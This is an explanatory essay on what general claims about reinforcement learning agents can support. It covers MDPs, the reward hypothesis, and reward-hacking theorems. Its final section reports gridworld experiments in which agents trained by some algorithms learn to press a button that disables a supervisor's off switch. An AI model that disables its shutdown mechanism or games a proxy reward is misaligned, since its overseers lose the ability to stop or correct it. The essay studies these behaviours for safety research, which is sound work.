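# Which reinforcement learning systems support general claims about agent behaviour

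## What reinforcement learning specifies and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn from the consequences of its own actions. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. It does not need to be shown the correct action. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve how language models follow instructions and solve mathematical problems.

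People also make general claims about agents trained with reinforcement learning: that they seek power, exploit mistakes in the reward, or come to want the reward itself, or that they don't. How widely such a claim can apply depends on what all reinforcement learning agents must have in common, which is rather little.

### The formal problem

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a start state s₀, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

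A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy collects a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The return is their discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value function Vπ(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows π. The action-value function Qπ(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows π from then on. Each can be computed from the other:

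Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qπ(s, a)

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

The problem is to find a policy that makes Vπ(s₀) as large as possible. Such a policy is optimal.

A delivery cart starts each day at a depot and has two routes. The short route earns 2 and ends the day. The long route earns nothing at first. With probability 0.8 the cart then reaches a market, where a delivery earns 4 and ends the day, and with probability 0.2 it breaks down and the day ends with nothing. With γ = 0.9, the action-value of the short route is 2 and that of the long route is 0.9 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.88, so the optimal policy takes the long route. A policy that chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin has a value of 2.44. With γ = 0.5, the action-value of the long route falls to 1.6, so the optimal policy takes the short route. The two routes have equal value at γ = 0.625. The discount factor is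 therefore part of the task's definition, because changing it can change which behaviour is optimal.

The blog post *Why Reinforcement Learning is Important* defines the general reinforcement learning problem without states. The probabilities of the next observation and reward depend on the entire history of observations, rewards and actions, and a policy maps such histories to actions. The Markov decision process is the special case in which the latest observation summarises the history. Neither definition includes a neural network, a memory, a plan, or a procedure for improving the policy.

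### Four things that share the name

"Reinforcement learning" may mean the task formulation, a learning algorithm, a trained policy, or a whole system that keeps learning while people use it. Statements that are true of one of these are often false of another.

The task formulation consists of the cart's routes, probabilities, rewards and discount factor. These determine that the long route is worth 2.88, whether or not anyone builds a cart.

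A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a policy or a value estimate in response to experience. The reinforcement learning formulation does not specify which of the dozens of available algorithms to use.

A trained policy is the result of one particular training run. For the cart, it could be a single table entry that maps the depot to the long route. If the first few long trips all happened to end in breakdowns and the algorithm then stopped trying the long route, the run would leave the cart on the short route, and that policy would still be a product of reinforcement learning. A trained policy also doesn't need to receive any reward. Once training has stopped, the owner can disconnect the reward signal and the cart will drive as before, which is important to the dispute over whether agents pursue reward.

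The system that keeps learning consists of the current policy, the algorithm that is still updating it, and the stream of new data. Such a system can exist even where nobody set out to do reinforcement learning. *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a company that trains a model to stop members from cancelling a paid subscription. When the company retrains the model, some of the remaining members are there because the earlier version persuaded them to stay, so each version shapes the data for the next. A description of any one version leaves out this effect, and *Three seasons of RL* notes that changes in such a system over time are hard to capture in model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with a model.

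### Families of learning algorithm

Value-based methods estimate the action-values and read the policy off the estimates: in each state take the action with the highest number, with an occasional random choice so that the alternatives get tried. The best-known of them, Q-learning, moves its estimate after every step by a fraction α towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

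Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the cart's estimate for the long route is 0, its estimate for the market is already correct at 4, and α is 0.1. One successful trip raises the long-route estimate to 0.36. Each breakdown lowers that estimate by 10%. After many trips, it fluctuates around 2.88.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy directly instead of deriving the policy from a table of values. The agent acts according to its current probabilities, and the algorithm then makes the actions that preceded a high return more probable. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the parameters θ by αG∇log π(a | s), which moves them in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, scaled by the return G. Most implementations first subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average return. For a cart that chooses between the long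 and short routes by tossing a coin, the average is 2.44. Subtracting it turns the return of 3.6 for a successful long trip into +1.16, while a breakdown becomes −2.44 and a short trip −0.44. The long route averages +0.44 over its successes and failures, so its probability gradually rises. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

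Evolutionary methods make many slightly altered copies of a policy, run each for whole episodes, and build the next generation from the copies that earn the most total reward. They do not trace the reward back to individual actions. They also need no gradient, so they can be used on policies that aren't differentiable.

Model-based methods use an explicit model of the environment to predict what actions would lead to before the agent takes them. The designers may supply the model, as DeepMind did with the rules of the game in AlphaZero, or the agent may learn it, as in AlphaZero's successor MuZero. A model-based cart would log its breakdowns, estimate their rate at one in five, and calculate the 2.88. Model-free methods have no such model, so they can be slower to adjust when something changes. If the market cuts its payment from 4 to 1, a model-based cart that has seen the new price once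 can recalculate the value of the long route as 0.72 and take the short route the next morning. A Q-learning cart with a small α has to make several more long trips before its estimate drops below 2. Some systems combine features of both families. AlphaZero, for example, uses a learned value estimate and a learned policy together with a search through possible moves.

### Three unlike tasks in one notation

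Go fits the formulation easily. The state is the board position, plus enough history to apply the rule against repetition. The actions are the legal moves, and the opponent's reply is part of the transition. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, including every move before the last. Precup (2022), in *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, puts the game at roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions, with about 200 moves to a game and about 200 options at each. The difficulty lies in solving the task, which can still be stated in one line.

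Image classification can be framed as a reinforcement learning problem with only a few changes. The state is a picture, the actions are the possible labels, and the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. Each episode lasts one step, so the discount factor has no effect, and the next picture does not depend on the previous answer. The one real difference from ordinary supervised learning is that the algorithm sees only the reward, not the correct label. With ten labels, a wrong guess rules out one and leaves nine.

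In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of many thousands. The transition just adds the chosen token to the end of the text. The reward can be any score for the finished text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the researchers collected people's comparisons of pairs of summaries, trained a model to predict which summary people would prefer, and used that model as the reward function for a summarisation policy. Writing a fifty-token summary is then an episode of fifty actions, scored once at the end.

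The position paper *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that present-day AI agents face exactly the reinforcement learning problem because they receive observations and feedback and take actions with delayed consequences. It concludes that their failures are instances of problems the field has studied for decades. This equivalence concerns the problem an agent faces, so it holds however the developer trained the agent. An engineer can use it to identify which known difficulty a failure resembles, but not to predict what a given agent will do.

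### A problem statement or a technique

In 2020 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, argued from this breadth that reinforcement learning is a way of framing a task as an optimisation problem for a machine to solve, rather than a technique. On this view, it is very nearly the most general framing there is, and even life fits it. Anyone who tries to formalise "doing a task well", or even "being something that acts freely and wants things", without adding further constraints will end up writing down reinforcement learning.

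Others had taken much the same view of the formulation, sometimes as praise. *Why Reinforcement Learning is Important* recommends it because it states almost any AI problem cleanly without presupposing the solution, and adds that nobody can solve it in full generality for the same reason. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, Christiano deliberately uses the term in this wide sense. He assumes only that the algorithm receives its objective as numerical rewards. The "environment" is whatever computes those rewards, such as a board game, a human reviewer or a program that checks logical formulas, and an "action" can be internal, such as forming a representation. He quotes Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Richard Sutton, as saying that any supervised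 task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task, but concedes that his own usage is probably wider than Sutton and Barto intended.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reasoned that if nostalgebraist is right, one should be very reluctant to say anything about reinforcement learning agents in general, because they are too diverse. He has also pointed out that a common textbook definition, in which the task is to use observed rewards to learn a good policy, includes natural selection, with the genome as the policy and reproductive success as the reward. Under that definition, a claim about every reinforcement learner would also have to be true of natural selection.

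The inference is hard to avoid under the wide definition. But few people who use the term "reinforcement learning" have natural selection in mind, and a notation that can express everything may still have a typical use. Byrnes works with a narrower, admittedly loose, core definition, in which a system's outputs can be better or worse, but nobody has the right answer for any particular output, even afterwards. The system therefore has to explore, trying things out and then favouring what worked.

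This definition includes both model-free and model-based methods, though some people would exclude model-based methods, which Byrnes regards as a central case. It excludes a base model, meaning a language model that has so far only learned to predict the next token of existing text, because the text contains the right answer at every step. It also excludes an image classifier that learns from labelled pictures. The same classifier would be included if it saw only the reward and never the label, because it would then have to guess and explore. Whether a system counts therefore depends on the feedback it receives, even when the task is the same.

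The line matters to Byrnes because the second and third conditions make a system's outputs harder to predict. A base model given a prompt that resembles ordinary internet text will probably continue it in the same style. Someone who has read AlphaZero's source code can predict that it will tend to win, but almost nothing about which move it will choose in a complicated position. This general claim about predictability has some content, but it is modest and mostly concerns how much an observer can know. The core class also remains very wide. Byrnes grants that natural selection has its own version of exploring and then exploiting, with mutations as the trials.

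### The reward hypothesis and its limits

All of this assumes that a reward signal can capture the task. Sutton calls this assumption the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose can "be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives over time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Two groups of researchers have defined that phrase precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

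In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider a designer who wants a learning agent to do a task and can use only a Markov reward, one that depends on the current step and not on the history. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their simplest example is a grid in which the state is the agent's position and the task is "always move the same direction". Four policies are acceptable: always north, always south, always east, and always west. No Markov reward makes all four strictly better than every other policy.

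A smaller example from the same paper shows the mechanism. There are two states and two actions, and the agent passes through both states whatever it does. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. If "first action here, second action there" is optimal, and the reverse is optimal too, then both actions are optimal in both states. Using the same action twice is therefore also optimal, which is what Alice wanted to rule out. The problem arises because the state leaves out information the task depends on. If the state of the grid world included the agent's last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move would express the task well enough.

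Abel and colleagues found such cases when they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some had no Markov reward that would express them. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers warn that the trends may be specific to their environments. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists for a given finite environment and task, and constructs one if it does.

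Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask instead which goals qualify. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a Markov reward and a discount (which may vary from step to step) can represent it if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
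- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, does not change which side is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

With these four alone a reward always exists, but only in a trivial sense. One defines it as the change in the utility of the whole history at each step, and computing it may then require a complete memory of that history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. It says that putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history then unrolls one step at a time:

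u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This explains the two-state case, where an agent that used the first action at the start should use the second action next, and vice versa. The agent's initial choice reverses the preference, but a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink or cancel a preference, not reverse it.

Some ordinary goals violate the other axioms. For example, a taxi might need to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy balance at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 with a balance of 0. Plan B earns 3 with a balance of −1, which breaks the constraint, so A is better. Suppose the taxi instead follows one of these plans on half the days and charges on the other half, which earns 0 with a balance of +1. The mixture with A earns 0.5. The mixture with B earns 1.5 and is now better, because its balance is exactly 0 and meets the constraint. This reversal violates independence.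 Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that constrained goals can also violate continuity. A goal that penalises variance in the return can violate the fifth axiom, and a richer state again fixes that violation.

Completeness may be the most questionable of the five. It requires an agent either to prefer one of two outcomes or to be indifferent between them, so the agent cannot treat them as incomparable. Some philosophers hold that values such as justice and mercy are incomparable in this sense. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis therefore means limiting oneself to goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Whether that is a serious loss depends on whether a rational agent could have goals that involve such values, which the theorem does not establish.

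Even a reward that expresses a goal perfectly determines only which policy is best, not which policy a learner will reach. Abel and colleagues count a reward as successful when it gives the right policies the highest value from the start state. The full version of their paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), lists the effect of reward on the agent's learning dynamics among the questions still to be studied. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. The cart's reward made the long route optimal from the first day, but in the unlucky run the cart still ended up on the short one.

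## How to state a general claim, and why the unrestricted form fails

The delivery cart is a counterexample to the claim that "reinforcement learning agents avoid damage". With a discount factor of 0.9, its optimal policy takes the long route, where the cart breaks down one day in five. This assumes that repairs are free. If a breakdown instead costs x, due when the market would have paid, the long route is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 4 − 0.2x) = 2.88 − 0.18x. Once x exceeds about 4.9, this is less than 2, the value of the short route, so the optimal policy takes the short route. Whether the claim holds for the cart therefore depends on the repair cost, which the claim doesn't mention.

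### The parts of a claim

Before anyone can check a general claim about agents, its author has to settle five things:

- Object: whether the claim concerns a learning algorithm, a trained policy, or a whole system that is still learning.
- Class: which algorithms, policies or systems it covers.
- Behaviour: what they do, described closely enough that two observers would agree on whether it happened.
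- Situations: where they do it, such as in the training environment or in a new one.
- Strength: whether they always do it, usually do it, can do it, or need not do it.

In the loose sentence, "avoid damage" could mean refusing any route with a risk of breakdown, choosing the safer of two routes with the same reward, or giving up a route after it has gone badly. Whether a cart gives up a route depends on whether it is still learning or following a fixed policy. If repairs are free and the step size is 0.1, four breakdowns in a row lower a Q-learning cart's estimate for the long route from 2.88 to 1.89, and it switches to the short one. A cart whose trained policy is one fixed table entry keeps taking the long route however often it breaks down.

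The strength of a general claim determines what counts as evidence for or against it. One counterexample refutes "always", while one example establishes "can" or "need not". Failing to find an example, however often, refutes neither of the latter two. "Usually" requires a population to count over, such as tasks, reward functions, or training runs with different random seeds, and the share that shows the behaviour may depend on which population is used.

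The claim could be restricted to the policies that table-based Q-learning produces after 10,000 simulated days on the cart's two routes, with a step size of 0.01, a random choice of route on one day in ten, and a breakdown cost of 10. The corrected claim would be that these policies take the short route in at least 95 of 100 runs, as long as the breakdown rate stays at one in five. This version is long and might be false, but a student could check it in an afternoon. Most of its length comes from specifying which policies it covers. If it left out the breakdown cost, for example, it would again cover carts that do best on the long route.

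### No standard model of an agent

Classes of environment are much easier to name than classes of agent. A theorem can begin "in every finite Markov decision process", and readers know what it covers. For example, every such process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan look for a canonical mathematical model of an environment and one of an agent, and find a clear answer only for environments. They describe Q-learning, a possible candidate for the agent model, as "just one instance of the logic that could underlie an agent". They add that the field struggles even to separate model-based from model-free agents precisely, although some definitions exist.

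*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* calls for a standard model of agents, partly because it might lead to "general laws governing agents (if they exist)". In March 2026, Abel still held that the field had no such model, according to Hadi's account of his journal-club talk, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*. He did show a candidate, the bounded agent, which has a finite set of internal states, a rule for updating them, and a policy that maps them to actions. Almost any program on a real computer fits that description, so a law about all bounded agents would have to be very weak, and the doubt in "if they exist" is justified. The model may be more useful for defining narrower classes, such as agents with at most a thousand internal states.

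### The dispute over the word "agent"

The word "agent" can also imply a claim that nobody has argued for. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, Turner objects to the field's habit of calling trained policies agents. He wants to find out which training procedures produce systems that plan, pursue goals and understand their own situation. He compares calling every trained policy an agent at the outset to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". He recommends the word "policy" because it is neutral.

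The name "reinforcement learning" is not evidence that an algorithm leads neural networks to plan. Researchers were already using the name in 1995, before deep learning, and they hadn't chosen it by studying which algorithms have that effect. Turner considers three other reasons to associate reinforcement learning with agency, but calls none of them strong evidence. It works for video games and robots, which look like jobs for an agent. It can reinforce behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In many algorithms, the policy's current behaviour also affects its later training data. He gives some weight to the good evidence that animals, including humans, learn by something like reinforcement learning, since some humans are agentic some of the time. On balance, he leans towards the view that reinforcement learning can combine a pretrained model's abilities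 in pursuit of goals. But he treats this as an empirical question, which can't be settled by the fact that PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Turner accepts the word "agentic" for a policy that turns out to plan internally towards a goal. A reader who reviewed the post thought Turner had a valid point but took it too far, and proposed two definitions. Under the first, an agent learns a model of its environment, uses the model to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plan. Under the second, an agent effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, so it has to do well in many different environments. By either definition, the whole learning system fits the word "agent" better than the policy it produces, which may be useless outside its training environment. The case for calling the system an agent is strongest when it keeps learning while people use it.

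The term "agent" does fit some systems, and the disagreement is mostly about what to call the others before anyone has looked inside them. In a general claim, "agent" is harmless if it means whatever chooses the actions. It misleads when an argument starts from that meaning and concludes that the system plans or has goals. "Policy" is also ambiguous. AlphaZero's "policy network" only suggests moves, and the search then chooses which one the program plays, so a claim may be true of the network but false of the program.

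### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Two short constructions show that maximising reward does not by itself force any behaviour on these systems. Unrestricted claims therefore can't be defended on the grounds that all these systems maximise reward.

Take a task that never ends, with γ below 1, and let the reward be the same number c for every action in every state. The return is then

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

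whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. If episodes can end early, the argument needs c = 0, because otherwise an agent could gain or lose by prolonging an episode.

For any deterministic policy π in the same kind of task, some reward function makes π the only optimal policy. This function gives a reward of 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for every other action. An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more. If another policy departs from π in some state with probability p > 0, its expected total from that state is at most (1 − p) + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) − p, so it is not optimal.

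"Only" here requires judging policies from every state. If we judge them from the start state alone, any policy that differs from π only in states π never reaches will tie with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a variant that gives a reward of 0 for the actions π takes and −1 for the rest, which also works when episodes vary in length. If π randomises, their variant still makes it optimal, but never the only optimal policy.

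With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, and the construction gives each one a reward that makes it the unique optimum. So for any behaviour that all agents are said to show, some deterministic policy does not show it, unless the environment leaves no alternative, and some reward makes that policy optimal. In a task this small, table-based Q-learning can find that policy given enough exploration, so the counterexample is an agent that someone could train. The claim that every agent succeeds at its task also fails, because in some environments no learner succeeds. The claims that hold without restriction mostly say what agents can do or need not do, for example that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can seek damage but need not.

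### What "it maximises some reward" leaves out

A statement predicts something only if it rules something out, and "it maximises some reward" is compatible with all 1,048,576 policies. An observer who sees the cart take the long route can say it maximises a reward for long routes, and he could have explained the short route in the same way.

The claim regains some content under further assumptions, such as that the observer knows the reward independently of the behaviour, perhaps from the designer's code. If the cart's reward is money and its policy is optimal at current prices, it takes the long route while the market pays 4 and the short one if the market pays only 1. A cart whose only reward is 1 for choosing the long route keeps choosing it. Both carts behave alike until the price changes, so an observer can tell them apart by changing it.

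Another option is to limit what the reward can depend on. Suppose there are two rooms and two actions, "stay" and "switch", and the reward depends only on which room the agent is in. If one room gives more reward, the only optimal policy is to go there and stay. An agent that always switches is therefore maximising a reward of this kind only if the reward is the same in both rooms.

It also helps to know how an agent would rank the policies below its favourite. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, in which the action determines the next state. Its four deterministic policies can be ranked in 24 strict orders, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them. None of those 12 puts the two policies that use the same action everywhere in the top two places. If an agent ranked those two policies first and second, no reward function could account for its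 ranking, although one could account for either choice alone. Another approach makes claims about most reward functions, using a probability distribution over them.

### A theorem that changes with its class

Even a proved result can reverse when the class changes. Skalse and colleagues study reward hacking, in which an agent does well by the reward that its designer wrote down and badly by what the designer really wanted. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the written one, the proxy, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of policy π under each. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

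J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose that changing from policy π′ to policy π raises an agent's value under the proxy reward but lowers it under the true reward. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable, and improving one can never worsen the other. This is easy to achieve in two uninteresting ways. A reward can be trivial, meaning that every policy in the set has the same value under it, or the two rewards can be equivalent, meaning that they rank the policies in the same order.

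Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable as long as the robot chooses rooms deterministically. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning only the attic gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true reward (1 versus 2).

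When the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, adding policies that randomise to the class makes the rewards hackable, even though the rooms and the rewards stay the same. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails has a value of 0.5 under both. Changing from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy value by 0.5 and lowers the true value by 0.5.

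Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial or they are equivalent. The proof uses visit counts F(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. A policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)F(s, a) over all states and actions. The visit counts of stochastic policies fill a solid region, so a small enough step in any direction from a point inside it reaches the visit counts of another policy. Each non-trivial reward has a direction in which value rises fastest. Unless both rewards have the same direction, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other.

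The result still holds under some sensible-looking restrictions, such as allowing only policies whose value is within a small margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies. This is because each of these sets still contains a small solid region.

A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, has no solid region. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues prove the opposite result, that every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with it and not equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative while avoiding trivial rewards. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is the required proxy. The result requires only that the set contain at least two policies with different visit counts.

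That condition is slightly too weak, as a set of exactly two policies shows. Suppose policy A cleans the whole house and policy B cleans only the attic, with true values of 3 and 1. There are only three possibilities for a proxy: it ranks A above B and is equivalent to the true reward, it ranks B above A and is hackable with respect to the true reward, or it ties them and is trivial. Now add policy C, which cleans the attic and the bedroom and has a true value of 2. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen gives A, C and B values of 2, 2 and 1. It reverses no ranking, so it is unhackable with respect to the true reward. It is also not trivial, because it ranks A and C above B, and not equivalent to the true reward, because it ties A with C.

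*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A set of only two policies never meets this condition, because two points always lie on a line. The paper treats the omission as a minor oversight in the earlier proof, which is fair, but the condition is easily lost when someone shortens the theorem to "any finite set".

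The same paper replaces the two rewards with two transition models, such as the real environment and an agent's imperfect model of it. Over any set with a solid region, some pair of policies again has opposite orders under any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent. The reassuring result does not carry over to finite sets, even with the extra condition. In one counterexample with two states and three policies, the policies have the same order under every transition model, so no non-equivalent pair exists.

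A weaker claim, which limits only the size of the disagreement, holds for every set of policies. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for any state and action the two models never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any set of next states. Then, if 1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ), no policy can be better than another by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, this excludes reversals larger than 0.1, where the highest possible value is 10.

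Hackability is only a "can" claim, meaning that a harmful change of policy exists in the set, though training may never make it. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising the proxy led to hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts good behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but that training would hardly ever come across. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

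*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one. It also calls the standard for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive", because only a rescaled version of the true reward can meet it. This second objection is fair for the set of all stochastic policies, but not for the cleaning robot's eight deterministic policies, where the proxy that leaves out the kitchen meets the standard. The abstract of Skalse and colleagues' own paper contains a similar error. It says that two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. This omits equivalent rewards, which their theorem allows.

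## Restricting the claim by learning algorithm

In an ordinary Markov decision process, Q-learning and a thorough evolutionary search should find equally good policies, so naming the algorithm adds little to a claim about the agent's final behaviour. It adds much more when someone can interfere with the agent's actions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some algorithms then produce agents that leave an off switch alone, while others produce agents that disable it. Much of the difference comes from one term in the learning rule.

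### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

A Markov decision process assumes that the agent always executes the action its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor, plus a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy. The actions that really take place follow the empirical policy:

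π̇(a | s) = P(a | π, s)

If nobody interferes, the two policies are identical and the process is an ordinary Markov decision process. Otherwise, the function can describe a supervisor who overrides a robot near a cliff, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, or a damaged motor. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity before letting the network act.

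An agent can raise its return under interference in two ways. It can steer towards states where interference is rarer, for example by disabling an off switch before it enters the corridor where people use the switch. It can also adjust its policy so that it loses less from interference in the current step. An algorithm may favour one kind of policy, both, or neither.

### What each algorithm learns from a step

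Sarsa, named after the state, action, reward, state and action that go into each update, works like table-based Q-learning: after each step, it moves one table entry by a fraction α towards a target. In both algorithms, the entry is the one for the action that the agent executed, even if its policy had chosen another. The target is the reward R plus a discounted estimate for the next state S′, and there are three versions of it:

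- Q-learning: R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a)
- Virtual Sarsa: R + γ Q(S′, A′), where A′ comes from the agent's own policy in S′, whether or not the agent goes on to execute it
- Empirical Sarsa: R + γ Q(S′, A″), where A″ is the action that the agent does execute in S′

Without interference, A′ and A″ have the same distribution, so virtual and empirical Sarsa are effectively the same algorithm. Anyone using Sarsa with interference has to choose between them.

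Q-learning computes its target as if the best next action were certain to be executed unmodified, and virtual Sarsa does the same for the action the policy selects. Empirical Sarsa's target accounts for the modification, but only from the next step onwards. When the agent then picks the action with the highest value, it still treats its current choice as certain to be executed unmodified.

Evolution strategies have no table and no target, only the expected return of a whole policy to maximise:

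E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | π]

The total reward already includes the effect of every modification, in the current step as well as later ones. If an evolution strategy finds the best policy, that policy is therefore the best one for the process with the interference included.

### A drink before work

Suppose an agent first chooses whether to drink, and then chooses between "finish", which gives a reward of 10, and "stumble", which gives 0. Drinking gives a reward of 1, but afterwards the environment replaces "finish" with "stumble" half the time. Abstaining gives 0, and "finish" then always works. Rewards are not discounted.

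In the state after drinking, the algorithm credits a reward of 10 to "finish" each time the agent really does finish, and a reward of 0 to "stumble" each time it stumbles. The table entries for these actions settle at 10 and 0, and both are correct. Q-learning's error comes one step earlier, when it takes the larger entry as the value of having drunk. It therefore values drinking at 1 + 10 = 11 and abstaining at 10, so the agent drinks. Virtual Sarsa also values drinking at 11 once its policy reliably chooses "finish".

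Empirical Sarsa averages over the actions the agent executes, which after drinking are "finish" half the time and "stumble" the other half. It values drinking at 1 + 5 = 6 and abstaining at 10, so the agent abstains. Direct reward maximisation compares the same two numbers, because they are the average returns from drinking and abstaining.

The Q-learning agent keeps drinking and earning 6 on average. More experience does not help, because the table entries already have the values that the algorithm's rule gives them. If the environment replaced "finish" with probability p instead of one half, empirical Sarsa would assign drinking a value of 1 + 10(1 − p), and its agent would drink only for p below 0.1. The Q-learning agent would drink for any p below 1. So for any p between 0.1 and 1, agents trained with table-based Q-learning drink and those trained with empirical Sarsa abstain. This general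 claim rules out some behaviour and needs no assumption about how clever the agents are.

### Whisky and an off switch

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two small grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In Whisky-Gold, the agent earns 50 for reaching the gold and loses 1 per step. It gets 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way, but most of its moves are random after that. In Off-Switch, the way to the goal leads through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. The designers wanted the agent to skip the whisky and leave the button alone.

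For the new experiments, Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid from six by three cells to four by two. Random moves do less harm in a smaller grid, so they biased these moves away from the gold. After the agent drank the whisky, the environment replaced 90% of its choices with a random move, which was left or down with probability 0.4 each and up or right with probability 0.1 each. They also added a cell to Off-Switch to hold the stopped agent, so that interruptions would depend only on the current state. The table-based agents explored at random 10% of the time. The evolution strategy was UH-CMA-ES, which is designed to handle noisy returns.

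The paper is inconsistent about the number and length of the runs. Its plots show 15 runs per algorithm in each environment, but the appendix gives 10. The appendix gives the length as 10 million steps, but the results table gives 100 million. The measure was whether the final policy, at the first point where the paths split, was more likely to head towards the whisky or the button than away from it. According to the appendix, all runs of the same algorithm gave the same result on this measure.

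| Algorithm | Value of drinking in the example (abstaining = 10) | Drinks in Whisky-Gold | Disables the switch in Off-Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 11 | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | 11 | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6 | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | 6 | No | Yes |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both grids. An agent whose estimates leave out later interference leaves its off switch alone, but it also drinks. The result for virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch is the least certain of the eight, because the average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training and some runs went back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed step size they used there.

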